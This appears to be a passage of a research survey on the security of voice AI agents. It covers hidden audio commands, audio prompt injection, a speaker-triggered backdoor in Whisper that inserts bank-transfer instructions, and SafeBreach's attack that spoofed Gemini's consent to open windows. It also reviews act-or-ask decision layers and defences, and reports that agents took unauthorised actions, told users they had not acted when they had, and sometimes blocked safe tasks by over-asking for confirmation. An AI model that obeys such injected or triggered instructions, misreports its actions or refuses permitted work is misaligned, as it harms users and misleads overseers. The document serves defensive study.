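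The evidence that people would not notice the changes is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The method disguises the changes as the natural echo of a room. Chen and colleagues measured sound quality with software and, unlike Carlini and colleagues, did not test people's perception directly. They also compared the altered recordings with versions of the originals that already had echo added, so the scores do not reflect the effect of adding echo. Even so, a listener who has never heard the original might well take the echo for a feature of the room.

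The attack also worked less often on longer recordings. With the smallest model, it succeeded 97% of the time when the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute recording, but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering twice as much of the longer recording raised the success rate to 89%.

Chen and colleagues told Microsoft and Mistral AI about the problem and tested several defences. They added a warning about prompt injection and some examples to the model's instructions, which lowered the attack's success by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. They also had the model check whether its own answer fitted the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. It was better at spotting obviously malicious answers than needless refusals.

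Another method hides parts of the audio from the model and measures how much its answer changes. When set so that the two error rates were equal, the best version wrongly flagged about 21% of harmless audio and missed about 21% of attacks. The researchers also adapted WaveGuard, an older defence for speech recognisers that slightly distorts the sound and checks whether the output changes, but it did little better than guessing.

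The best defence measured how much of the model's attention went to the recording compared with the user's request. Altered recordings drew attention away from the request. The detector caught 93% of them, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were malicious. The researchers then tested an attack by someone who knew about the detector and shifted the model's attention less. The detector caught 69% of these recordings, and the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

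Even with the better result, the detector could raise many false alarms in normal use. If half the test recordings were malicious, the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. If a service processed a million recordings a day and 100 were malicious, the detector would catch 93 of those but also flag about 19,000 harmless recordings. A service could reasonably hold back a payment or an email when a recording is flagged, but blocking every flagged recording would annoy many users. The detector also needs access to the model's internal workings, so a company that rents a model would depend on the provider to run the detector.

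Removing the agent's permission to send email would have stopped the calendar theft however well the recording worked.

### A speech model that someone has tampered with

An attacker who can alter the speech model before the victim starts using it may not need to change the audio. One way to do this is with a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into a model that makes it misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Earlier audio backdoors usually relied on an added sound. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) used a person's normal voice instead. The altered model transcribes most people correctly but changes its output when the target speaks.

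This is a supply-chain risk. The attacker could be an employee, a compromised model provider, or someone who publishes a modified version of a popular model. They also need recordings of the target. Two minutes of real speech was enough in these tests, and that much would be easy to get for a politician or a chief executive.

In the simplest test, the altered model replaced the target's words with a fixed sentence. For the main target, it did this in 90% of new recordings with OpenAI's Whisper recogniser and 97% with Nvidia's Parakeet. Other voices triggered the replacement in at most 2% of the main test recordings. The replacement was much less consistent for four other targets, occurring in 50% to 68% of their recordings with Whisper. Voices similar to the target's could cause more false alarms, up to 11% in one group.

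Krčo and colleagues then trained Whisper to add an instruction to transfer $5,000 when it transcribed the target's speech. It added the instruction to 93% of the target's recordings and about 2% of other people's. Four language-model agents in a simulated bank received the altered transcripts and made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Multiplying the two rates suggests that roughly 45% to 77% of the target's utterances would have led to a transfer. With Qwen2.5-Omni as the speech model, the instruction appeared in only 77% of recordings, but one agent then made the transfer 95% of the time. The abstract gives slightly different figures, 97% for adding the instruction and at most 87.5% for making the transfer.

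An agent would have difficulty spotting this attack because the false instruction arrives as part of the user's own message. A filter that looks for commands in web pages or documents would not examine that message. A person reading the transcript would see the transfer but could not tell from it that the speaker's voice had caused the transfer.

A subtler version added or removed a negation, such as "not". It made the intended change in 35% of the target's suitable recordings, which is much less reliable, but the person reading the transcript would see a plausible sentence. In the study of speech errors by Wang, Su and Xiong, changes to negation caused more wrong actions than any other type of error.

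Further training on clean speech was one of two defenses tested against the backdoor. On Whisper, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 55% and 66% for two targets to 2% or less, even when the training included no recordings of the targets. It was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni, where one general set of clean recordings reduced the average success rate only from 46% to 32%. For one of the two targets, only training that included her voice removed the backdoor completely.

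The second defence changed the speaker's voice before the model processed it. This left the backdoor active in at most 13% of recordings. But the backdoor's success rate rose to between 53% and 99% if the attacker expected the defence and included disguised voices when tampering with the model.

A company can also compare the model it receives with the original. On one standard test, the tampering raised Whisper's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2% but Parakeet's by only about one percentage point, so good accuracy does not prove that a model is safe. Wang and colleagues say that records of where a model came from can help a company avoid a suspicious copy, but don't show how the model behaves.

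### Defences that examine or change the signal

*DolphinAttack* recommended microphones that suppress ultrasound. This is the cleanest fix for ultrasonic commands because it removes sound that voice assistants do not need, but it requires new hardware and so does not protect existing devices.

The researchers also suggested detecting ultrasonic commands and subtracting them from the audio, and they built a software detector. It correctly sorted all 14 test recordings, all of which contained the same synthetic wake phrase. The test shows that ultrasonic commands leave detectable traces, but it is little help in estimating how often the detector would fail in a home.

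Wang and colleagues describe EarArray, a system for devices with several microphones that compares how strongly each one picks up the same sound, which can reveal ultrasound. Two other systems, NormDetect and MicGuard, check for sound that differs from normal recordings or contains traces of an injected signal. All three depend on the hardware and the type of attack, and Wang and colleagues are unsure whether such methods would detect new attacks.

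Carlini and colleagues tested two defences against distorted speech. The first randomly removed a small part of the audio, on the theory that distorted commands are already hard for the recogniser to understand. At their preferred setting, the share of distorted commands that the recogniser transcribed correctly fell from 42% to 27%, while accuracy on normal speech dropped by only one percentage point. A stronger setting cut that share to 7% but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points, which users would probably find unacceptable.

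Their second defence was a detector, which caught 99.8% of the distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. When they tried it on 51 commands made with full knowledge of the recogniser, it caught 69.3%. The researchers had not designed those commands to fool the detector, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

The table compares the defences that researchers tested in the studies above.

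| Defence | Result in the main test | Harder test | Tested against an attacker who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound detector (*DolphinAttack*) | Sorted 14 of 14 recordings correctly | None | No |
| Removing part of the audio (Carlini and colleagues) | Hidden commands recognised fell from 42% to 27% | A stronger setting reduced this to 7% but harmed normal speech | No |
| Distorted-speech detector (Carlini and colleagues) | Caught 99.8% | Caught 69.3% of a stronger kind | No |
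| Protective signal (Liu and colleagues) | Blocked over 98% | Still blocked over 98% at other ultrasonic frequencies | No |
| Attention detector (Chen and colleagues) | Caught 93% | Caught 69% | Yes |
| Disguising the voice (Krčo and colleagues) | Backdoor worked in 0% to 13% of recordings | Backdoor worked in 53% to 99% | Yes |

Researchers tested only two of the defences against attackers who knew about them, and both defences became much weaker. The two are very different, but the results are a good reason to distrust the high figures in the other rows. Attackers can read the published papers, and they can often buy the device and practise.

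A product would also need several of these defences at once. *Sok*, a survey of voice-control security by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), found that most defences address only one type of attack. Each extra detector adds false alarms, and cleaning up the sound can remove information that an audio model needs, such as tone of voice. Wang and colleagues also found that researchers have mostly tested these methods on speech recognition or speaker verification. There is much less evidence on complete agents that remember information and use tools.

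A simpler measure is for the phone to beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command, which can alert an owner who could not hear the command. Carlini and colleagues concluded that an attacker would find it very difficult to cancel out the beep with another sound. They were more worried that people would get used to the signal and ignore it. The signal also helps only if somebody is there and can still undo the action.

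### Use outside laboratories

None of these studies documents a criminal using ultrasound, a laser, distorted speech or an altered recording against a real victim. The researchers attacked their own devices, ran models on their own computers, or sent test recordings to commercial services. The bank transfer was a simulation. The 2017 hamburger advertisement deliberately set off speakers in people's homes, but people could hear it.

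Attackers may have easier options. Someone close enough to use *DolphinAttack* could often speak to the device when nobody is around, and attackers can steal passwords remotely. Some cases may also have gone undetected, because an owner who came home to an unlocked door would be unlikely to suspect ultrasound.

Altered recordings seem more likely than ultrasound or lasers to become a practical problem, because an attacker can send one file to many people without going near any of them. The file still has to reach an agent whose model is similar enough to one the attacker can study, which is easier when companies build agents on openly available speech models.

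## Deciding whether to act, ask or stay silent

A voice assistant that has misheard a request, or picked one up from a television, does no harm if it stays silent, and usually little harm if it asks first. Designers of spoken dialogue systems studied this choice decades ago, but they could assume that only the user was talking. An assistant with an open microphone also has to allow for speech from anyone in the room.

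### How older systems chose

Older systems usually compared the recogniser's confidence in the words with fixed thresholds. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation*, the documentation for a commercial dialogue product, describes a system that accepts results scoring above a high threshold, rejects those below a low one, and asks the user to confirm anything in between.

A fixed cutoff doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, worked with a conference-room booking system. They used data to estimate how serious misunderstandings were compared with wrong rejections, and set a different threshold for each state of the conversation.

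Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, also considered the effort of asking. The study used a system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city. Skantze counted the syllables that questions and errors added to a conversation, because the total number of syllables spoken best predicted user satisfaction. Getting the destination wrong added about 262 syllables, so the system should nearly always confirm it. Mishearing how many storeys a building had added so few that asking was never worthwhile.

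Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, had already applied similar reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email, estimated how likely it was that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then opened the calendar, asked, or did nothing. Horvitz gave a value to acting and to not acting, both when the user wanted help and when they did not. These values were used to calculate how likely it had to be that the user wanted help before acting was the better choice.

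Recognition confidence measures only how sure an assistant is of the words, so it is not enough for deciding whether to act on speech from an open microphone. Latif and colleagues simulated an assistant that acted when its confidence in the words was at least 0.8 and asked the user otherwise. It asked the user about 65.5% of proposed actions, yet still carried out 34.6% of the commands meant for someone else.

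### The act-or-ask threshold

Latif and colleagues base the decision on p, the probability that an authorised user intended the action. Let G be the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one, and κ (kappa) the cost of asking, mainly the user's time and patience. An agent that acts gains G with probability p and loses C otherwise. If the user's answer always settles the matter, an agent that asks gains G minus κ. Acting is at least as good as asking when:

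> pG − (1 − p)C ≥ G − κ

Rearranging gives (1 − p)(G + C) ≤ κ. The left side is the expected loss from acting without asking, since a wrong action causes harm and also forgoes the gain. Solving for p gives the threshold:

> p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C)

With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, asking is worth 0.7 whatever the action, while the value of acting depends heavily on C. The table uses p = 0.857, the product of three independent confidences of 0.95 that the speech was addressed to the assistant, authorised and understood.

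| Cost of a wrong action (C) | p needed to act | Value of acting at p = 0.857 | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.97 | −0.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.997 | −13.4 | 0.70 |

Three scores that each look excellent are therefore, when combined, barely high enough for reading out the weather and far too low for placing an order. For p to reach 0.97, each score would have to be about 0.99. Without the assumption of independence, p would be between 0.85 and 0.95, which is still too low for placing an order.

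Questions also fail sometimes. In Skantze's data, users failed to confirm a correct guess a third of the time. If one question in five fails, and ignoring a real request loses only the gain from acting on it, the threshold for acting without asking falls from 0.85 to 0.75 for C = 1, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for C = 10. Unreliable answers are therefore a reason to ask less often about songs, but make little difference to how often an assistant should ask about payments.

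Latif and colleagues find that asking is better than staying silent when the probability that the speech was addressed to the agent exceeds κ / (G + M), where M is the penalty for ignoring a real request. With M = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.2. They suggest a higher threshold in practice, because a device that questions people who were not talking to it is irritating.

None of this determines what C should be. The harm from wrongly unlocking a door is hard to quantify, and according to the paper, designers can often describe such harms only in words, such as "hard to undo". The formula is most useful for showing how quickly the required evidence rises once a mistake is worse than a nuisance.

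### Taking the decision out of the model

Latif and colleagues propose a decision layer, a component between the language model and the tools. The model can only propose a tool call. The decision layer holds the call and chooses whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. It uses six scores:

- how likely it is that the speech was addressed to the agent
- how well the voice matches the enrolled user
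- how confident the system is about the words
- how far different tools agree about the content
- whether the speaker seems to have finished
- how risky the action is

They tried simple cutoffs on these scores and also fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the speaker matches" can be partly true. (Fuzzy logic is unrelated to fuzzy intent matching.) One rule keeps the agent silent when the speech probably wasn't addressed to it. Another makes it ask when the action is risky and it is only moderately confident of the words. If two rules tie, the agent follows the more cautious one.

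In their example, a user orders a parcel to house number fifteen while a bystander says "fifty". The scores are 0.9 for addressedness, 0.85 for the voice and 0.55 for the words, and multiplying them gives a p of about 0.42. Placing the order requires a p of at least 0.97, so the agent asks, "fifteen or fifty?"

The fuzzy rules take less than a tenth of a millisecond to run. A voice check takes 12 milliseconds, and a separate detector that judges whether the speech was meant for the agent takes 9 milliseconds. Asking the agent's own audio model to judge this typically takes 142 milliseconds, which a user might notice, so a separate detector is more practical.

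### Results in simulation

The simulation had 200,000 proposed actions. Latif and colleagues assumed that 70% of the speech was addressed to the agent, that 90% of speakers were authorised, and that 40% of actions were high-risk, and they set C = 10. They also invented the score distributions, so the results are useful for comparing rules but not for predicting error rates in a home.

| Rule | Wrong actions | Wrong high-risk actions | Questions asked | Valid requests served |
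|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 58.7% | 58.5% | 0% | 59.1% |
| Confidence in the words only | 14.0% | 14.2% | 65.5% | 94.8% |
| Fixed cutoffs for addressedness, voice and words | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58.9% | 96.6% |
| The same cutoffs, but always confirm high-risk actions | 0.8% | 0.00% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Hand-written fuzzy rules, untuned | 5.4% | 1.9% | 50.3% | 87.9% |
| Fuzzy rules tuned on data | 1.1% | 0.02% | 62.0% | 94.5% |

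Most of the improvement came from evidence about who spoke and to whom. Adding this evidence with crude thresholds reduced wrong actions by nine-tenths and slightly reduced the number of questions asked.

The untuned hand-written rules are readable and sound sensible, so a product team that checked them only by reading them would probably have approved them. But they allowed nearly a hundred times as many wrong high-risk actions as the same kind of rules after tuning. When the researchers made the simulated recogniser overconfident, the untuned rules' rate of wrong high-risk actions rose from 1.9% to 7.4%.

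Always confirming high-risk actions gave the best overall result, ahead of more elaborate methods. The tuned rules did better when asking carried a higher penalty or when only 10% to 20% of actions were high-risk. However, one attempt at tuning to maximise expected benefit alone produced an agent that never acted and asked 78% of the time.

### Results on recordings

For recorded speech, Latif and colleagues used the side-talk recordings from WearVox, with Qwen2-Audio as the agent. They tuned the rules on 30% of the recordings and tested them on the rest.

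| System | Side talk acted on | Valid requests served | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides alone | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% |
| Confidence in the words only | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% |
| Best prompted model | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% |
| Tuned fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% | 31.2% |
| Tuned fuzzy rules, addressedness judged from the audio | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% |
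| Tuned cutoffs, addressedness judged from the audio | 7.4% | 85.0% | 33.0% |

The decision layer reduced the share of side talk that triggered an action by about four-fifths, and using fuzzy rules instead of plain cutoffs made no significant difference. The reduction was similar with two other audio models, from 46.8% to 9.1% and from 33.9% to 7.1%. Judging from a transcript whether speech was meant for the device worked much worse, because people often use the same words with each other as they do with a device.

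The drop in served requests from 88.4% to 84.6% understates the downside. The 84.6% assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If one in five questions fails, the figure falls to 79.0%. That 5.6-point gap implies that the agent asked a question on about 28% of valid requests and served only about 57% without one.

The layer also interrupted people who were not talking to it. Judging by the published rates, it asked a question after about 38% of side talk and stayed silent after only about 54%. If each interruption counted as much as a wrong low-risk action, the fuzzy rules would only tie with the best prompted model. Under that weighting, a setting with fewer questions was the better compromise, with the agent acting on 13.2% of side talk and interrupting 17.9% of it.

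The comparison with prompting is also a little unfair. The prompts instructed the model to stay silent unless its user was addressing it, and the best one had it reason about who was speaking to whom. None of the prompted models asked questions. Some of the layer's advantage therefore comes from being able to ask, an option a designer could also give a prompted model.

To find out which scores mattered, the researchers fixed one at a time to a constant and tuned the rules again:

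- Without addressedness, side talk acted on rose to 33.8% on the recordings, and wrong actions rose almost ninefold in simulation.
- Without the risk score, the total number of wrong actions barely changed, but wrong high-risk actions rose fivefold on the recordings and 65-fold in simulation.
- Without confidence in the words, the agent served fewer requests, because it no longer asked about commands it had misheard.

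The risk result shows why an overall error rate is a poor safety measure. An agent can make more of its mistakes with payments without making more mistakes overall.

WearVox has no enrolment recordings of the users' voices, so the researchers set the voice score to its maximum for everyone. The 7.9% therefore covers speech meant for somebody else, but not a guest who asks the device to unlock the door. VGBench gives some evidence on that problem. On this benchmark, the decision layer raised the share of bystander commands that the agent correctly ignored from 3.1% to 65.8%. On the 214 items with an enrolled voice, removing the voice score lowered this share to 52.1%. Even at 65.8%, the agent responded to about a third of the bystanders' commands with a question or an action.

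A voice match also says nothing about permission. A child with an enrolled voice may still have no right to order a television.

### Waiting before risky actions

An agent that commits late delays a risky action until the speaker has finished, which can keep it from acting on words the speaker is about to correct. Latif and colleagues' general rule is that the agent should keep listening while the expected benefit of hearing more exceeds the downside of waiting. They tested a simpler version in which the agent waits only before high-risk actions.

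In simulation, when a high-risk request included a correction, an agent that acted without waiting followed the outdated words 38.6% of the time. Waiting only before risky actions reduced this to 2.4% and added an average of 0.44 seconds. Waiting before every action added 1.08 seconds but left the rate at 2.4%, so delaying harmless requests did not improve safety.

No one has tested this rule on recorded speech. The 2.4% is probably optimistic, because waiting until the end still left many outdated actions in Hu and Wang's test on real recordings. Latif and colleagues also treat late commitment as a hypothesis until someone tests it on natural corrections.

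The decision layer delays only the tool call, so waiting need not make the conversation stilted. For example, the agent can keep talking while it delays a payment.

An agent that says nothing may still be acting. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin and colleagues found that Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply in 22 of 100 recordings, but called tools in 86% of those cases. Agents that called tools early did not necessarily interrupt the user. Grok made the most early calls but usually let the user finish speaking. A developer who tests an agent's restraint only by listening to it would miss these calls.

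### A separate layer or a better-trained model

Latif and colleagues argue that audio agents now fail more at deciding what to do than at listening, and that larger models alone will not fix this. As part of their evidence, they cite Ray and colleagues, who attributed 79% to 90% of failed customer-service calls to the agent's behaviour. This evidence is weak because that category includes transcription errors, which are failures of listening.

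Better evidence comes from agents that work from text rather than speech. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but the other version has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. A model passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

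The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act and held back correctly in 59.1% of the others. The second figure somewhat understates how often they held back, because the benchmark also fails an agent that stops without explaining why, which happened in about 18% of these cases. In roughly another 22%, the agent carried out the action or gave an answer it should have withheld.

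Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. In 2.6% of cases, the agent acted and then told the user that it had not.

A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered version. The models were also about as likely to refuse when the stakes were higher. They refused 63.0% of the altered tasks that would change something and 62.0% of those that only asked for information.

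Despite these findings, training may still be able to teach restraint. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers should make restraint a separate training goal. Between generations, Claude models gained 13 points at holding back and Gemini models gained 22, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse. Claude Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. All 17 models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher.

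For audio, VoxGate is the strongest evidence for training, since it ignored 91.3% of bystander commands in its main test, well above the decision layer's 65.8%. Latif and colleagues reply that a model trained this way does not weigh the risk of an action, cannot ask a question, and needs retraining when conditions change. The first two limits apply to VoxGate but not to training in general, since a developer could reward a model for asking before it makes a payment. They argue more persuasively that the two approaches can be combined, with the trained model's output serving as the decision layer's addressedness score.

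In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) compared instructions in the prompt with a checkpoint outside the model. They gave text agents 120 simulated tasks in which acting would be unsafe and 24 in which the user had supplied everything needed. The checkpoint intercepted each tool call, looked for missing fields, tried to verify the current state, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had authorised the action.

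| Model | Unsafe actions blocked: no policy → prompt → checkpoint | Safe tasks completed: no policy → prompt → checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% → 83% → 90% | 79% → 4% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% → 76% → 90% | 29% → 8% → 79% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% → 78% → 90% | 71% → 79% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 82% → 91% | 46% → 63% → 92% |

With the prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Prompting improved both safety and usefulness for GPT-5.4-mini and the Gemini models, so it doesn't cause this problem in every model. For all seven models tested, the checkpoint blocked more unsafe actions than the prompt did. Each of the 24 safe tasks moves the last column by about four points, so small differences there mean little.

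There is a strong case for a separate layer for privileged actions, even if models can learn when to act. A company can set the layer's rules for payments without retraining anything, apply them to every call, and inspect them after an accident. Training is the more promising way to improve the scores the layer uses, especially for telling who is speaking to whom.

### When an attacker raises the scores

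The act-or-ask rule can approve an unauthorised action if its input probabilities are wrong. Suppose an attacker plays a clear clone of the owner's voice close to the microphone, and the system assigns 0.99 for addressedness, 0.99 for the voice and 0.999 for the words. The estimated p is 0.979, which exceeds the 0.97 threshold for an action with C = 10, so the system opens the door. The true probability is zero, because no authorised user asked for anything.

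Latif and colleagues did not test this. Their closest experiment was a simulation that inflated one kind of score at a time. When they inflated addressedness, so that a score of 0.3 became about 0.62, the tuned fuzzy rules acted on 4.5% of side talk, up from 0.2%. Other rules that used all three kinds of evidence acted on 7.2% to 13.0%. When they inflated confidence in the words, the tuned rules that took account of risk still kept wrong high-risk actions to 0.3% or less.

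Those results are reassuring about a badly calibrated sensor, but they provide little evidence about an attacker. The researchers inflated every score by the same formula, so a weak request still ranked below a strong one. An attacker would raise only the malicious command's scores, and might raise all of that command's scores at once. The paper lists attack success rate as a measure for future evaluations but does not report it.

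Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian took more account of attackers in their design but did not test any attacks either. They argue that the model judging authorisation should receive only the user's message, so that planted text cannot mislead it, but in their experiment it received the whole conversation.

Scores would be harder to forge all at once if they came from independent sources. The AudioHijack attack transferred poorly between unrelated families of models, so a recording that fools one recogniser might produce different words in another. If it did, the score for agreement between tools would fall, and the agent would ask instead of acting. This is plausible, but no one has tested it with the decision layer.

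If the risk score comes from a fixed list of tools, as it did in the experiment on recordings, it is the only input that sound should not be able to change. This favours the plain rule of confirming every high-risk action, however good the other scores are. A perfect voice clone could meet the threshold in the act-or-ask formula and unlock the door, but the plain rule would require the attacker to answer a question first.

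## What a spoken yes or a familiar voice proves

In 2018, an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a married couple talking at home and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle, according to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation*. Before sending it, the Echo had asked two questions aloud, and the second was a request for confirmation.

### How the Echo got its answers

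Amazon's explanation was a chain of four mistakes:

1. The Echo woke because a word in the couple's conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. It interpreted what they said next as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa spoke the name and asked, "right?", then interpreted yet more conversation as "right".

Amazon called this string of events unlikely and was looking for ways to make it even less likely, according to Android Central's *An Amazon Echo sent someone's private conversation to one of their contacts*. It would be very unlikely if the mistakes were independent. For example, if background talk after a false message request had a 1 in 100 chance of being mistaken for a contact's name and the same chance of being mistaken for a yes, only one false request in 10,000 would lead to a message.

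But the same two people were still talking in the room, and the Echo treated what they said as answers. Each question narrowed the range of possible answers. When the answer should be a name, a matcher may pick the closest contact even if nobody said a name, and people often say "right" in conversation. If their talk had a 1 in 5 chance of passing each of the two questions, one false request in 25 would go through.

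The confirmation failed in the same way as the request because both depended on the same microphone and speech recognition. Checking who was speaking would probably not have helped, since the voices belonged to the people who lived there.

Newer assistants still open the microphone for replies. Gemini does so automatically whenever it asks a question. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* also describes an optional setting, Continued Conversation, that keeps a home speaker listening for a few seconds after each answer.

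A confirmation has to deal with four threats:

- **Mishearing:** the right person makes a request and the system gets it wrong.
- **A bystander:** the system picks up speech that no authorised user meant for it, such as a guest's command, a television or the couple's conversation in Portland.
- **Crafted audio:** an attacker plays prepared sound, such as a cloned voice or a hidden command.
- **A misled user:** the right person approves something they have misunderstood.

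### A yes to a question the user did not hear

Gemini can read out an Android phone's notifications, so anyone who can message the owner can add text to the assistant's input. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the security researcher Or Yair showed that such text could make Gemini treat an ordinary "yes" as permission to open the windows of the owner's house.

In earlier work, SafeBreach hid instructions in calendar invitations. Some got around a block on immediate action by having Gemini wait for the user's next routine reply before acting. Google added protection against this. When Yair tried the delayed method again through notifications, Gemini refused every time.

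Gemini opened the window if it had first asked the user about it and the user had said yes. Yair concluded that Google's check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output to decide whether a yes made sense. This check was weak because Gemini's output could differ from what the user had heard or understood.

Yair found two ways to create that difference. In one, Gemini asked for permission in a language the user did not know, then asked something harmless in the user's own language. In the other, the request for permission appeared on the screen, but the speech software did not read it aloud. The user answered the harmless question, and Gemini took the answer as consent to open the window.

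The user and the system disagreed about what "yes" referred to, yet every score discussed so far could have been high. The owner was speaking to the assistant in their own voice, and the recogniser could have transcribed the word perfectly. Latif and colleagues' three conditions would also all hold for that word.

Yair used the same flaw to save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the victim's recent messages. The earlier calendar attacks had achieved neither. The memory belongs to the user's account, so a false entry made through a phone can affect Gemini on other devices.

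Voice makes this kind of deception easier because people often listen to notifications while driving, when they are not looking at the screen, and a question from the assistant prompts them to answer quickly. SafeBreach published demonstrations but no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the method worked.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google treated it as a high priority. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, which screens for hostile text, had mitigated the attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google made the fix on its servers, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique against real victims. Users can also stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

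Filtering hostile messages blocks the route Yair used, but it does not confirm that the user heard the question. A similar trick might therefore work if misleading text reached the assistant another way. A stronger check would accept a yes only in reply to a question that separate software had written and the user had received.

How the assistant asks for consent also matters. Sabir and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of voice assistants about consenting to data sharing, then tested spoken notices with 160 people. The interviews identified five factors that make these notices effective: context, control flow, modality, timing and the voice that delivers them. A separate voice for permission questions might help people notice that their answer has consequences, but it would help against an attack like Yair's only if the language model could not use that voice.

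### Reading the value back

In a read-back, the system repeats what it understood before acting on it. This should catch mishearings better than a bare "is that right?", because the user can compare what the system heard with what they meant. However, recent tests show that voice agents often fail to use the user's correction.

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) gave agents 200 short tasks in which they had to call a customer and fill in missing information, such as a name, address or date. The agent could submit the record only once, and every character had to be correct. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, so the instructions were clear enough to follow.

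The simulated customer was unusually helpful, giving each value when asked, spelling accurately and correcting wrong read-backs. Even so, the agents got the value wrong on the first attempt for 69% of fields with GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting, 65% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and 42% with Grok's voice agent. Of the wrong values that the agents checked, only 27%, 37% and 24%, respectively, ended up correct.

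Out of every 100 fields, GPT-Realtime-2 got about 69 wrong at first, checked about 46 of those, and corrected about 12 of those 46. Agents often repeated the original mistake or invented another value instead of using the correction.

Ray and Barres also looked at 347 initially wrong values from the three systems to see which checks went with a recovery.

| What the agent did after getting a value wrong | Ended up correct |
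|---|---|
| Neither read-back nor spelling | 10% |
| Asked for spelling only | 24% |
| Read the value back only | 26% |
| Did both | 35% |

The agents chose when to check and may have checked harder values more often, so these figures do not measure exactly how much each step helped. Still, they show that a value can be wrong after a read-back, even when the customer listens carefully.

The agents were also poor at choosing when to check. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini checked about two-thirds of their wrong values and half of their correct ones. Grok checked nearly everything, right or wrong. All three made more effort with unfamiliar values, but none checked more often with the customer voice it understood worst. A user whose accent an agent has trouble understanding may therefore get no extra protection.

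Giving the agents a fixed procedure for spelling, read-back, correction and confirmation helped much more. It raised single-attempt success by 15 to 37 percentage points and made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer. Ray and Barres also used a stricter measure, which was how often a system completed the same task in a normal call, a noisy call and a call with interruptions. That rate rose from 14–41% to 37–54%.

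More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-Realtime-2. On the stricter measure, its score rose from 15% to 20% when it chose its own checks, but fell from 45.5% to 38.5% when it followed the fixed procedure.

Success depended heavily on the type of value. Without the fixed procedure, agents succeeded under all three conditions for 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but only 10% of postal addresses, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medication names. Dates and phone numbers have a predictable format, which helps the agent rule out some mishearings. The format of an email address, such as one that identifies who should receive a payment, helps much less.

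Requests with several values are harder still. Even with the fixed procedure, only 53% of calls with three fields had all three right, although 75% of the individual fields were correct. Checking each field against the expected answer and retrying errors raised success on calls with more than one field from 64% to 82%. A real system can do this only if it has something to check against, such as a customer record, and no record shows how much money the customer wants to send.

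Real users could easily do worse than the simulated one. The simulated customer did not have to recognise the agent's speech, so a read-back that sounded wrong could not confuse it. A separate check found clear speech defects in 2.1% to 4.1% of the agents' utterances. A person might also miss the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty", or say yes before the sentence ends.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) marks down customer-service agents that take an irreversible action without first clarifying a request that is ambiguous or contradicts the records. In one example, a traveller claims that a flight was four hours late, but the system shows a delay of 45 minutes. The agent should resolve the discrepancy before rebooking.

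*EVA-Bench* also treats reading back codes, dates, names and amounts as standard practice, even when the transcript appears to match the user's words. A recogniser can turn different sounds into the same text, so the transcript may look right even when the recogniser has made a mistake.

A system can finish a task without following these rules. Across 213 scenarios, GPT-Realtime-1.5 reached the correct final result 74% of the time, but the judge found a policy violation in 69% of its conversations. The average violation rate was 78% for the three speech-to-speech systems and 53% for the seven cascades. These figures cover all policy violations, not only missing confirmations, and some cascades may have broken fewer rules because they stalled before reaching the risky step.

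Agents sometimes missed the user's yes. They went silent until the call timed out, often right after a short answer such as "Yes, that's correct". In five of the seven cascades, short replies preceded 52% to 68% of these timeouts. Missing a yes is annoying but safer than inventing one, because the agent takes no further action.

For a payment, the safest read-back would use the exact amount and recipient that the software is about to send. If a language model composes the read-back separately, the read-back can give the amount as "fifteen" while the tool call contains 50. A user who meant fifteen would then approve the payment, and the software would send 50.

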